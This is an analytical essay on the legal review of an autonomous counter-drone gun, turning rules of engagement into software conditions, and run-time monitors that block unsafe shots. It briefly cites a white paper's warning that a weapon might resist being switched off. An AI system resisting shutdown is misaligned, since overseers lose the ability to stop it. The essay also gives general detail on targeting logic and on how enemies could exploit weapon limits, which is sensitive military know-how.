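The rule of distinction protects civilians and their property, not the attacker's own forces, so it would not cover shooting down one of the base's own transport aircraft, even though that would be a disaster. A lawyer would therefore pay special attention to objects that matter less to the safety engineers, including civilian drones.

The gun's rules do not distinguish between military and civilian drones. A drone carrying explosives towards the runway is a lawful target, while a farmer's drone surveying a nearby field is a civilian object, even if both came from the same shop. The classifier may correctly identify both as drones and still give the operator no reason to hold fire at the farmer's. Transponders do not help much, because small drones rarely carry the kind that crewed aircraft use.

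Unguided shells also come down somewhere, whether or not they hit. A reviewer would want to know where they fall, and what happens to the wreckage of a drone that was carrying a bomb. The review might end by approving the gun for this base on conditions such as these:

| Condition | Legal reason | Evidence the lawyer needs |
|---|---|---|
| The base closes the sector to civilian drones, publishes the closure, and the operator holds fire on any that stray in without threatening the base | Distinction and precautions | Records of local drone traffic; trials with civilian models |
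| The gun never fires along lines that would drop shells or wreckage on the market or the town | Proportionality; limits on effects | Shell trajectories, failure rates of self-destruct fuzes, debris measurements |
| In heavy rain the operator must approve each target | Distinction | Error rates at each level of rainfall |
| The operator checks for expected civilian flights, including air ambulances, before switching to automatic fire | Precautions | Trials showing that operators receive this information in time |
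| The approval lapses if the base changes the ammunition or moves the gun | The evidence covers only this gun at this site | A record of every change |

The second condition matches one of three ways Sari suggests to handle legal judgements that arise after activation. The weapon could return the decision to a person, make it itself, or hold fire. Holding fire requires the least from the software, and Sari thinks current systems cannot make proportionality judgements. But an enemy who works out where the gun will not fire can send drones in over the market.

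### When a change calls for a new review

McKee and Colclough describe a scenario from a 2025 symposium in which an enemy puts tyres on its tanks and the other side's autonomous weapons stop recognising the tanks. Engineers can retrain the software, perhaps in hours, but lawyers then have to decide whether the retrained weapon is still the one they reviewed.

A Pentagon directive on the law of war requires a legal review of every new or modified weapon. US Army policy is looser for weapons already in the field. A soldier's modification voids the earlier legal opinion if it substantially changes the weapon's intended use or anticipated effects.

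A third test comes from the *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft by the international expert group on lethal autonomous weapons (GGE on LAWS). Under this test, states should review modifications that have "a significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects.

The choice of test could decide whether anyone reviews a change to the air-base gun. Suppose the enemy starts sending larger drones shaped like light aircraft, and engineers retrain the classifier to accept them. The gun still fires the same shells to shoot down drones, so an officer applying the Army's test could conclude that the old opinion stands. Under the Geneva draft, the change would qualify for review because the software now identifies targets differently. The draft seems the better test here, since the gun is now more likely to fire on a civilian light aircraft.

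Even that test is hard to apply, because engineers often cannot tell in advance whether a change is significant. Wood and Hamilton note that small changes to a dataset or training process can alter a large model's behaviour considerably, in ways that are hard to interpret. Someone therefore has to test the new version to find out whether it needs a review. The lawyer could set limits on error rates beforehand. Testers would then repeat a fixed set of trials after each retraining, and the legal opinion would stand if the error rates stayed within those limits in every environment.

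McKee and Colclough propose that headquarters review the basic system once and that lawyers in the theatre of operations check later modifications. They also want the Army to define more strictly what counts as a substantial modification, including when retraining on new enemy tactics requires a fresh review. *International Law and Weapons Review* argues that Article 36 is flexible enough for states to choose the process that suits them. That flexibility allows such a scheme, but it also allows a state to set the threshold for a fresh review so high that hardly any modification requires one.

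Weapons that learn during operation are harder to review, because if each change created a new weapon, the reviews would never end. Lundgren and Wood consider such weapons almost certainly untestable, but the December draft is more permissive. Under the draft, states should prevent a system from significantly modifying its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". A gun that adjusted its own sector would clearly breach this. But the draft does not define mission parameters, so it might allow the gun to update its map of birds near the marsh, even though the map changes which faint tracks the gun ignores.

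A weapon's legal review can also become outdated when its software hasn't changed. In *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Colijn and Podar (2025) describe how accuracy falls when conditions differ from those in the training data, for instance when soldiers change uniforms during a long war. They say an earlier version of the Geneva draft placed "undue confidence" in testing. Their white paper relies on general AI research and invented scenarios, and its warning that a weapon might resist being switched off has little bearing on a gun whose software only classifies tracks. But the loss of accuracy under changing conditions applies directly to the gun, and would justify giving the legal opinion an expiry date.

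### The case for faster reviews

Forces benefit from retraining models on recent battlefield data, but Wood and Hamilton observe that testing a model can take longer than building its successor. If the review begins only when a weapon is ready to deploy, approval lags behind the technology, and any defect means reworking every later version built on it. They propose that NATO militaries place legal and operational advisers inside defence companies, to advise on request, so that review runs alongside development.

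For the air-base gun, an adviser could tell engineers in the first months that the trials must include civilian drones and failed transponders in heavy rain. Otherwise the lawyer might discover the omission years later, when the trials are over and the range is no longer available. Wood and Hamilton focus on the Pentagon's senior policy review, where they think time pressure is greatest, but they expect the same evidence to be useful for the legal review and testing too.

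The obvious objection is that speed removes scrutiny. Wood and Hamilton partly share this concern, and warn that many rules that seem unnecessary exist because of past accidents, some of them deadly. Their own proposal adds two risks, because an adviser who has spent two years helping to design a weapon may find it hard to reject, and a company that decides when to ask for advice can avoid awkward questions. Having a different lawyer sign the final opinion would reduce the first risk but not the second.

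McKee and Colclough would speed up legal review by moving some of it out of the Army's central review office, which they describe as "a single point of failure" that cannot keep pace with innovation at the front. Under their proposal, lawyers in individual units could conduct preliminary reviews, theatre headquarters could approve some categories of weapon, and a fast-track board could use AI to sort urgent cases. But a unit's lawyer advises the commander who wants the weapon immediately, and is unlikely to have the means to examine its training data. Local approval looks safer when headquarters has already set the error limits and the local lawyer only has to check test results against them.

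Neither approach shortens the trials much. The Pentagon's ten-day target for legal reviews of counter-drone weapons would leave little time to collect missing data, so the lawyer would have to rely on what testers had already produced.

### What states have agreed in Geneva

The Geneva expert group worked under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The treaty's protocols already cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). From 2024 to 2026 the group negotiated elements of a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons.

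The experts' December 2025 draft would prohibit using such a weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires. It also recommends legal reviews, realistic simulations, and training so that commanders and operators understand what the weapon can and cannot do. Many of these provisions use "should", and the draft presents the reviews as something states do "in addition to their legal obligations", although Article 36 already obliges most states to conduct them. *Box IV* (2026), Stop Killer Robots' March statement to the experts, asks them to delete that phrase and make the text binding.

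By June the draft also required the weapon's critical functions to be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, according to Sari. Reviewers could have measured test results against these criteria, but Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final text, which the group adopted in early September, omits them along with references to design and development. It names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening the text. The group's chair told a later meeting, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, that the text still requires states to be able to understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. Each state will have to decide how much testing that requires.

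The wording on legal reviews seems to have become firmer since then. In an automatic United Nations transcript of the last day, Türkiye lists the paragraph on them among those that use "must". Türkiye accepted the paragraph on the understanding that each state would conduct reviews according to its own existing obligations. That understanding removes much of the added force for a country outside Additional Protocol I.

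The treaty's Review Conference ended early on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that states instead gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. According to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026), nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Any single party can block a decision. The legal review of the air-base gun will therefore probably rest on Article 36 or national policy until at least 2028.

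The ICRC regretted the outcome. It wants a binding ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people directly, with restrictions on the rest. In a working paper before the experts' last session, the ICRC (2026) also proposed limiting autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", meaning objects that are military in themselves, such as tanks. The air-base gun does not target people, but a strict reading of this limit could stop it from firing automatically at many of the drones it is there to shoot down. A shop-bought drone carrying a grenade, for example, is arguably a military objective only because of how someone is using it.

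## Turning rules of engagement into software constraints

The law of war applies to the air-base gun wherever it is deployed, but its rules of engagement (ROE) are issued for each operation. A soldier can work out from an order what the commander wants, but the gun's software can only test data against conditions. Someone therefore has to rewrite each rule as a condition, which strips some rules of much of their meaning.

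### What the rules contain

Armed forces generally classify the rules of engagement for real operations. The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009) contains an unclassified menu of model rules for training and exercises, which any country can adapt. Many of the rules have blanks, which a programmer would call parameters, for a range, a weapon, a nationality or a kind of conduct.

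Rules on area and time set where and when a force may act. Rules on targets specify which hostile forces it may attack and which property it may not. Identification rules set the evidence it needs before firing. The strictest model rule requires a person to see the target, if necessary through binoculars or a periscope. Others allow identification by a stated number of methods from a list that includes electronic identification, thermal imaging, intercepted signals, and a track's origin and behaviour.

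Weapon rules restrict particular munitions or ways of firing them. Approval rules reserve a decision for a named commander, who can approve case by case or for a whole period, area or mission. Limits on civilian harm may forbid any attack that would foreseeably damage civilian property, even where the damage would be lawful.

Self-defence is relevant to all of these. Cole and colleagues treat it as a right to use force against an actual or imminent attack, and write that mission rules generally do not limit that right, though some countries let commanders restrict it. Countries also differ over whom it covers. According to U.S. Air Force doctrine, self-defence may or may not extend to defending others, and special instructions normally specify whether it does. The air-base gun would need such an instruction before it protected an ally's transport aircraft on the same runway.

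The handbook's default suits software well. If the rules do not mention an action, commanders must assume that they have no authority for it beyond self-defence, and a program can likewise block any action that no rule permits. The purpose behind a rule is harder to encode. According to the American *Operational Law Handbook* (2020), ROE may restrict targets or weapons to influence world opinion or limit escalation. A program that enforces such a restriction cannot detect when the political reason for it no longer applies.

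### Measurements, estimates and judgements

Software can check some conditions directly from measurements. It can use range, bearing and height from the radar to check whether a track is inside the gun's sector, and the clock to check whether the rules are still in force. These measurements contain errors, but engineers can state how large the errors are and leave a margin.

Software can only estimate other conditions, such as whether an object is a drone. No instrument measures this directly, so the classifier infers it from shape and movement and produces a score. How often a high score is wrong depends on the mix of aircraft near the base. Suppose the software recognises every drone but mistakes one crewed aircraft in 1,000 for a drone. At a quiet base, with 1,000 crewed aircraft for every drone, about half of the tracks labelled as drones would be aircraft with people aboard. At a base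 under attack, with ten crewed aircraft for every drone, about one label in 100 would be wrong. A score threshold that a headquarters chose for the base under attack could therefore be dangerous at the quiet one.

Some conditions have no agreed measurement, and hostile intent is the best example. Cole and colleagues define it as the threat of an imminent use of force and look for both the capability and the intention to attack. They list possible signs, such as aiming a weapon, adopting an attack profile or ignoring a warning, but add that no checklist can determine whether hostile intent is present. Forces are supposed to weigh the signs together with intelligence and the political situation.

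Proportionality is just as difficult, partly because the word has two meanings. In self-defence, it means using no more force than the threat requires, while in an attack it means the law-of-war limit on civilian harm. A program needs a separate test for each, and for attacks there is no agreed unit for comparing civilian lives with military advantage.

The handbook's model targeting checklist looks almost like a program. It has eleven steps, most of them yes-or-no questions, and several of the answers lead to the instruction not to attack. A computer could check whether a known building is on a no-strike list. But the checklist also gives one line each to predicting whether an attack will hurt civilians and judging whether the harm would be excessive, and putting these questions into a flow chart does not make them easier to answer. The last step instructs forces to keep monitoring and reassess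 if circumstances change, so a program would have to repeat the tests until the moment of firing.

### A rules card for the air-base gun

Suppose that a headquarters issues this card for one week of operations:

- Fire automatically only inside the assigned sector, from 0600 on 1 March to 0600 on 8 March.
- Engage only enemy drones and drones that show hostile intent.
- Identify each target by at least two independent means.
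- Never fire on a crewed aircraft, or along a line that passes within 200 metres of one.
- Use only shells that destroy themselves if they miss.
- Do not fire if shells or wreckage are likely to fall on the market or the town.
- In heavy rain, obtain the operator's approval for each engagement.
- Nothing in these rules limits the right to defend the base against attack or imminent attack.

An engineer and an operations officer might translate it as follows:

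| Rule | Condition in the software | Data and likely errors | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sector and dates | Shell and drone will meet within the sector, at least one degree inside its side edges; the clock shows a time within the week | Radar and clock; a one-degree bearing error is 35 metres at 2 kilometres | Some permitted shots near the edges |
| Enemy or hostile drone | Drone score above 0.95; track approaches the base; no match with a known friendly or civilian flight | Camera, radar, flight schedule; birds, strays and unlisted flights | Intent, and enemy drones that circle instead of approaching |
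| Two independent means | Radar behaviour and camera image each indicate a drone | Radar and camera; both may err at once | Real independence |
| Crewed aircraft | Line of fire stays 350 metres from every track that the software has not identified as a drone | Radar, camera, interrogator; missed or mislabelled aircraft | Safe shots between 200 and 350 metres |
| Shells | Ammunition code matches the approved type | Code entered by the crew; typing or loading mistakes | Almost nothing |
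| Market and town | Line of fire avoids blocked directions | Stored map, shell trajectories, wind; old maps and drifting wreckage | Whether anyone is in the market |
| Heavy rain | Rain below 8 millimetres an hour, or the operator has approved this track | Rain gauge and console; rain may be heavier near the target | Poor visibility from other causes, such as fog |
| Self-defence | None; the gun alerts the operator | Depends on the operator | Automatic fire under this rule |

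Even the sector rule takes some interpretation. If a shell needs 2.5 seconds to reach the far edge, a drone flying at 50 metres per second covers 125 metres in that time, so it could be inside the sector when the gun fires and outside it when the shell arrives. The condition therefore uses the predicted meeting point of the shell and the drone. The same delay explains the 350 metres in the rule on crewed aircraft, because a helicopter at 60 metres per second can come 150 metres closer to the line of fire while the shell is in the air.

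The identification rule depends heavily on its two tests being independent. Suppose the radar test mistakes one helicopter in 50 for a drone and the camera test mistakes one in 20. If the errors are unrelated, both tests will be wrong about one helicopter in 1,000. But a distant helicopter hovering nose-on looks slow on the radar and small on the camera. If the camera test mistakes every helicopter that the radar test does, both will be wrong about one in 50, twenty times as many. The software can't be used to determine which figure applies, so testers would have to measure how often both tests mistake the same helicopter.

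Hostile intent loses the most meaning when it is turned into a software condition. If the condition is that a drone approaches the base and matches no schedule, a farmer's drone that has lost its radio link and is flying home across the runway meets it, while an enemy surveillance drone circling at the edge of the sector does not. Adding speed or an ignored warning to the condition would change which drones are misjudged but would not eliminate the errors. The headquarters could instead close the sector to all other drones and declare any drone inside it hostile. The software could test for that, but only because a person had already judged the intent of every drone that might appear that week.

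Joined together, the conditions form a single expression. The gun fires only if

The software allows the weapon to fire only if the target is in the sector, the engagement is within the permitted period, two means have identified the target as a hostile drone, the shell is approved, and the shot is clear of aircraft, the market and the town. In heavy rain, the operator must also approve the shot.

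Each extra condition joined by AND makes the gun less likely to fire wrongly but more likely to let a drone through. If each of the eight conditions wrongly blocked 2 per cent of legitimate shots, independently of the others, together they would block about 15 per cent. The gun could then fail its requirement to bring down 90 drones in 100 even if every shell it fired hit its target.

Each condition needs three possible values: true, false and unknown. On this card, the gun holds fire and alerts the operator whenever a condition is unknown. Programmers have to distinguish a missing reply from a failed interrogator. If the interrogator works and receives no reply, that is some evidence of a drone, though a broken transponder could also be the cause. If the interrogator has failed, the lack of a reply is no evidence either way. Software that records both cases as "no reply" would treat its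 own fault as evidence of a drone. Holding fire when a condition is unknown also means that an enemy who can blind the camera can stop the gun from firing.

The helicopter returning in heavy rain with a damaged transponder shows that these conditions depend on one another. If the camera image is only a blur and the software records "unknown", the gun holds fire. If the software labels the blur a drone with high confidence, the rule on crewed aircraft does not protect the helicopter, because it excludes tracks identified as drones. Only the rain rule then stops the gun from firing automatically, because it does not depend on identifying the helicopter. The operator must still recognise the helicopter before deciding whether to approve firing.

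Rules of engagement can conflict. Suppose a drone dives at a transport aircraft while soldiers are boarding, and a rescue helicopter is 150 metres from the line of fire. The card forbids the shot because the helicopter is too close, but it also says that nothing limits the defence of the base. An officer could defend either firing or holding fire, but software needs an order of priority beforehand. Programmers should not choose it, because they would be deciding whose lives to risk. In this example, the headquarters rules that the helicopter's safety comes first, so the gun holds fire while the operator warns the soldiers and tries other defences. A country that does not let commanders restrict self-defence might have to set a different priority.

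### Brimstone and a rule its radar could not satisfy

Sometimes changing the software cannot make a weapon comply with a rule, because the weapon does not collect the data the rule requires. The Royal Air Force had this problem with Brimstone, a British air-launched missile that finds vehicles with its own radar. According to FlightGlobal, its designers intended it for use against massed formations of enemy armour, and its fire-and-forget mode posed a challenge to planners from the time it entered service, which Army Technology dates to March 2005.

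Defense Media Network's *Dual Mode Brimstone Missile Proves Itself in Combat* explains that in Afghanistan, a school bus full of children and a pickup truck full of insurgents looked much the same to the Brimstone missile's radar. New rules of engagement required a person to watch the engagement until impact. In May 2008 the air force issued an urgent requirement for a second way of guiding the missile, and engineers fitted a laser seeker in its nose beside the radar. An operator could then mark the chosen vehicle with a laser beam, and the missile would steer towards the reflected light.

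Defense Media Network has the modified missile in service over Iraq and Afghanistan in 2008, while RAF Museum's *MBDA Brimstone* gives 2009 for the missile's first operational use. The trade accounts give the same reason for the change, which is the need for human control and less risk to civilians.

MBDA kept the older fire-and-forget mode. Its *Brimstone* (2018) advertises that mode alongside an operator-in-the-loop capability "to meet restrictive rules of engagement", and its *Brimstone datasheet* (2023) still lists both. Keeping the older mode seems sensible, because a missile that picks out vehicles by itself is less of a problem where every vehicle within reach is an enemy tank. Brimstone's new seeker came three years after the missile entered service. The programme office for the air-base gun could learn from that delay, because a gun without a camera could not meet a visual identification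 rule by the following morning.

### Doctrine statements, the ethical governor and executable clauses

The US Navy has used systems that carry out orders automatically for decades. CNAS (2021), a report from the Center for a New American Security, traces this practice to air-defence networks of the 1950s, in which operators ordered engagements and computers could later send updates directly to the weapons. The navy's best-known system descended from these networks is Aegis, a combination of radars, computers and missiles that has defended American warships since 1983.

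Crews set the Aegis combat system's automatic reactions through doctrine statements, which are in effect if-then rules. If a track has a certain speed, height, range, direction and identity, the system issues an alert, recommends an engagement or, in the most automatic setting, launches a missile. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes settings that range from manual control to a mode that fires at matching threats without further human action. The captain approves the statements, and the crew can activate different ones for different threats and can inhibit firing.

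*MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a US military specification for ship combat-system manuals, requires writers to explain how crews enter doctrine by hand to select and adjust the system's automated reactions to threats and surroundings. The officers who draft a doctrine statement translate the rules of engagement into it themselves. The statement that reaches the computer contains speeds and ranges, but nothing that represents hostile intent. This keeps the system's task manageable and lets the captain see what will trigger a launch. It does not help when the identification is wrong, as it was when the crew of the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

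Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, wanted the machine to represent the rules themselves. In 2009 he and two colleagues, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan, described an "ethical governor", named after the device that limits the speed of a steam engine. The governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon that carries it out. It holds a list of prohibitions, mainly from the law of war, such as a ban on attacking a cultural site. It also holds a list of obligations from the ROE and the mission orders, such as an instruction to attack enemy convoys in a certain zone.

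The weapon may fire only if the attack breaks no prohibition and at least one obligation requires it. In symbols, for a proposed attack *a*, a set of prohibitions *F* and a set of obligations *O*:

permit(*a*) = (no *f* in *F* forbids *a*) AND (at least one *o* in *O* requires *a*).

If the list of obligations is empty, the weapon therefore never fires. If an attack passes this test, the governor compares combinations of weapon and release position to find one that would destroy the target with the least expected civilian harm. It blocks the attack if the expected harm from every combination exceeds a limit tied to the target's military importance.

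Arkin's group demonstrated this with a simulated drone. In one scenario, the governor blocked an attack on enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery. In another, it chose how to attack enemy vehicles near civilian buildings. The simulation supplied the identities of the fighters, the cemetery and the buildings. It showed that software can apply prohibitions consistently once it has the right labels, but it did not test whether real sensors would produce those labels. The limit on civilian harm also depended on inputs the program was given. People first had to put numbers on military importance and acceptable harm, so the program was enforcing their view of proportionality.

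Sanders (2009) addressed the narrower problem of automating ROE for missile defence in a US Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *Rules of Engagement Policies Automation for Ballistic Missile Defense System*.

The most recent proposal, *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), treats military orders as executable legal documents in a scheme called the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA). A planner writes a mission order in the ordinary format and pairs paragraphs of it with rules that a computer can run. Each rule states its condition, the act it permits or forbids, and any notice it requires. When an officer approves the plan, the system records who approved it and registers the plan to the particular machine. A component called a legal interlock then checks each proposed act and allows it, denies it or refers it to a named commander.

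The worked example is a fictional rescue drone in the mountains. Before launch, the drone receives the clauses it must apply on its own, which run on a dedicated chip. It refuses any manoeuvre outside those clauses, with or without a radio link, and its authority lapses at limits set in the plan. When the link returns, the drone sends a record of its decisions. For some kinds of attack, the scheme could also require several officers' systems to agree before a weapon fires. The air-base gun could require such agreement before switching on automatic mode, but hardly before firing at each of twenty drones that arrive together.

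AULA's main advantage over a doctrine statement is that investigators could trace each condition back to a sentence in an order and to the officer who approved it. The scheme can also reject data that someone has altered on the way from the sensor, but it cannot establish that the data were right to begin with. An unaltered image of a helicopter may still look like a drone. Blycha and colleagues leave lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper and list empirical validation among their open questions. They therefore have no worked lethal example yet to support their claim that the clauses would apply a commander's judgement to each engagement.

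### Context, intent and narrow envelopes

Many people object to turning ROE into software constraints because ROE depend on context and intent. The way forces write their orders supports this objection. Cole and colleagues recommend that political leaders explain their aims in plain language, so that commanders can respond sensibly as a situation develops. A commander who knows that the government wants to avoid escalation may let a surveillance drone go even though the rules permit a shot, but the gun's software would shoot it down.

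Defenders of encoded rules reply that a narrow enough operating envelope removes the need for such judgement. In a wartime sector that the base has closed to all other traffic, nearly every drone is hostile, so the gun does not have to assess intent because people have made that judgement in advance. Devitt (2023), in *Advance Control Directives*, asks whether people can in principle authorise an autonomous system's future acts through a contract made beforehand.

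Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 testing and evaluation practices in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, and their conclusions give the reply some support. They concluded that the record does not support broad claims about how AI agents will behave, but they thought testers could still support narrower ones, including claims about bounded missions and executable constraints, if the methods mature. They studied agents that plan, use tools and remember, and excluded narrow rule-based systems. A gun with a fixed classifier and a written list of conditions should be easier to assess than those agents, but the findings do not establish how well anyone could assess it.

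The reply is persuasive for the air-base gun as long as the facts behind the advance judgement stay true. Suppose that on the fourth day a neighbouring unit starts delivering blood by drone, or the two sides agree to a ceasefire at noon. The sensors and the conditions on the card would still work as intended, but the shots would now be wrong. The gun cannot detect a ceasefire. An expiry date limits how long such a mistake can last, and daily confirmation by the base commander would limit it further, but someone still has to notice the change and reach the operator in time.

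A narrow envelope also replaces some judgements with blanket refusals. The card bars every shot over the market, including one at three in the morning when the market is empty and a bomb-carrying drone is heading for a full barracks. An officer might lawfully take that shot. Headquarters could add opening hours to the map, then exceptions for festivals, but the list of conditions would soon become hard to check.

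The reply is much weaker for weapons that search over wide areas. Brimstone's fire-and-forget mode made sense against columns of tanks, where almost any vehicle in the target area would be a proper target. In Afghanistan, there were buses and pickup trucks around, and insurgents who mixed with civilians would seldom have been in an area small and empty enough to justify the same assumption, so the British put a person back in control. Encoded rules seem more defensible the more a force can control what enters the area. It can do so over its own airfield, but not where the enemy and the civilian population decide who is there.

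### Who may change the rules

Military practice already limits who may change ROE. Commanders may tighten the rules they receive but, as Cole and colleagues note, cannot authorise their forces to exceed them. A commander who wants more freedom sends a formal request to a higher authority, which replies with an authorisation. Some rules take effect only when a named commander sends a further message activating them.

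Software permissions can copy this structure. The gun's operator could stop the gun, narrow its sector or require approval for every shot. The base commander could also block more directions of fire. Only the headquarters that issued the card could widen the sector, relax the identification rule or change the order of priority between rules. Neither the manufacturer nor a maintenance engineer, acting alone, should be able to change any of these settings, even though both may have the technical means.

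This requires a clear test of tightening, which is that the new rules permit no shot that the old ones forbade. For the sector, the computer can check that the new wedge lies entirely within the old one. Raising a confidence threshold, however, can loosen the rules. Suppose that the rule on crewed aircraft applied only to tracks that the software had identified as crewed. If that label required more confidence, the rule would protect fewer of the doubtful tracks, and the gun could fire closer to a helicopter. The card avoids this by protecting every track that the software has not identified as a drone.

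A changed rule needs several checks before the gun uses it. The operations officer who requested it and a lawyer should each compare the condition with the wording of the order, because a program can work as coded and still implement the wrong rule. Engineers can then test the logic exhaustively. Eight conditions that can each be true, false or unknown give 3⁸, or 6,561, combinations. A computer can check them all in moments and find any case in which the gun would fire despite a false or unknown condition. This test would not reveal a bad threshold or an outdated map.

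Before the gun uses a new rule, engineers can replay recorded tracks from the previous weeks through the old and new rules and list every track that gets a different result. This could reveal, for example, that the new rule would have allowed a shot at an air ambulance. The replay covers only what has already flown past the base, so a new kind of target would need fresh trials. A second person should approve the final version, and the gun should record the version number with every decision. AULA would record each transfer of responsibility as a formal amendment, which would help an inquiry establish whose orders the machine was following.

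Encoding and checking a rule change takes time, and a headquarters may not wait for it. If an order at midnight forbids fire on drones from a neighbouring country and the engineers need until six to encode and check the change, the gun will run on the old rules for six hours. The operator could approve each shot by hand during that time if the console shows where a drone came from and only a few arrive at once. Otherwise, the commander must either switch the gun off or disobey the order.

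## Enforcing the constraints while the weapon operates

Once a headquarters has approved the conditions on the rules card, the gun must apply them before every shot. If engineers put the conditions in the same software that tracks and classifies drones, a fault in that software might disable them too. The usual alternative is run-time assurance, in which a separate, much simpler program, the monitor, checks each action the main software proposes and blocks or replaces any that would break a limit.

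### How the monitor works

The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s. Lui Sha, a computer scientist who helped develop it, explains the principle with a sorting program in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (2008). Suppose engineers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct but cannot prove the same of a fast one. They can still use the fast one if a small checker allows it only to rearrange the items, confirms that the result is in order, and switches to the slow program if the result is wrong or late. This works because checking that a list is in order is much easier than sorting it.

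On the air-base gun, the steps would be:

1. The main software merges the sensor data, classifies a track as a drone and proposes a shot.
2. The monitor predicts where the shell would go and how long it would take.
3. The monitor compares the prediction with the limits, such as the sector, the permitted hours, the blocked directions and the distance to other aircraft.
4. If the shot meets every limit, the monitor passes it on unchanged. Otherwise the fallback applies, which for this gun means holding fire and alerting the operator.

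Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give a general form of this rule. Let *x* be the machine's current state, *u* the proposed action, *b* the fallback, *F*(*x*, *u*) the state that would follow, and *S* a set of safe states. Then:

action = *u* if *F*(*x*, *u*) is in *S*; otherwise *b*.

*S* has to leave out some states that break no rule yet. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything, but its brakes can no longer prevent a crash. If a car is *d* metres from the wall and can brake at *a* metres per second squared, its speed *v* is safe only if *v*² ≤ 2*ad*. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop.

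Engineers choose *S* so that the fallback always keeps the machine inside it. The monitor accepts an action from the main software only if that action keeps the machine in *S*, and otherwise uses the fallback. A machine that starts in *S* therefore never leaves it, whatever the main software proposes.

The gun needs a similar allowance because its barrel turns while it fires a burst. If the barrel swings at 60 degrees per second and the trigger takes 0.05 seconds to cut out, the barrel moves 3 degrees after the monitor signals a stop. The monitor therefore has to send that signal at least 3 degrees before the barrel reaches the edge of the sector.

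An aircraft cannot stop in midair, so its fallback has to be a manoeuvre. Since 2014, American F-16s have carried Auto GCAS, a system that rolls the wings level and pulls up when the predicted path would hit the ground. Hobbs and colleagues describe how it saved a student pilot who passed out in a hard turn in May 2016. His aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds before the system recovered it. The same design works when the "main controller" is a neural network instead of a pilot.

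### What engineers can prove

Engineers can verify the monitor because they can state exactly what it should do. The sector limit, for example, compares a few numbers, such as bearing, height and range, with fixed boundaries. Nobody can define as exactly how a drone looks from every angle and in all weather, so engineers train the classifier on examples. There are also far too many possible camera images to test them all.

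The monitor does not depend on how the classifier works, so retraining the classifier does not invalidate the monitor's verification. If testers retrained the classifier to recognize a new type of drone, the proof that the gun stays within its sector would still hold. They would have to repeat the classifier's trials, though, because a gun whose main software proposed only bad shots would be safe but useless.

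Formal verification is a mathematical proof, usually produced with software tools, that a program or design meets a written specification for every input the specification allows. Tests cover only a sample of those inputs. A thousand test shots could miss a programming error that appears only when the bearing passes from 359 degrees to 0, while a proof would have to cover that case.

Sha lists three properties to verify. Faults in the complex software must not corrupt the simple component, the simple component must run on time, and it must work correctly despite every fault the engineers have allowed for. On the gun, engineers might run the monitor on its own processor and wire it into the firing circuit, so that the gun cannot fire without the monitor's signal even if the main computer crashes.

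Every such proof depends on assumptions. For the gun, engineers might prove that if the radar places every aircraft within 30 metres of its true position, the gun never fires along a line that passes within 200 metres of an aircraft. Testers then have to find out whether the radar is that accurate. If the radar misses a helicopter altogether, the assumption is false and the gun could fire towards the helicopter, even though the proof is still valid.

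Assumptions about the hardware can fail too. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, describe a robotic arm for capturing space debris, with 20 written requirements. Its run-time monitors detected faults that researchers had deliberately introduced, but in experiments, some requirements that had seemed to hold in simulation ran into the limits of the physical equipment. Damage in service can also make these assumptions wrong. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, in *RSimplex*, warn that a physical failure can change a machine's behavior so much that the original Simplex design no longer works. If a knock left the gun's barrel pointing two degrees away from its recorded direction, the monitor would check the wrong line of fire.

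Some fallbacks are themselves too complex to verify in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that engineers can use such a fallback safely if the system checks its output during operation. In one case study, neural networks keep groups of F-16s from colliding even though the networks sometimes produce unsafe commands. If a new plan fails the check, the aircraft can follow the last plan that passed. The air-base gun doesn't need this because its fallback, holding fire, is simple, but an armed drone that has to find its way home might.

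### Limits and the failures they cause

Each limit on a weapon prevents one kind of failure and makes another more likely:

| Limit | Failure it prevents | Failure it can cause |
|---|---|---|
| Area | The weapon fires outside its assigned sector | An enemy who learns the boundary attacks from just beyond it |
| Time | The weapon keeps firing after its orders have expired | The weapon stops during an attack because nobody renewed the orders |
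| Target class | The weapon attacks a type of object that nobody approved | A new type of drone gets through |
| Arming authority | The weapon fires during maintenance, or before an officer has approved automatic mode | An attack begins while the officer is away |
| Abort | An attack continues after the operator notices a mistake | A mistaken or forged abort order leaves the base undefended |
| Loss of link | The weapon fires when nobody can stop it | An enemy disables the weapon by jamming the link |
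| Loss of navigation | The weapon applies its limits in the wrong place | An enemy disables a mobile weapon by jamming satellite signals |

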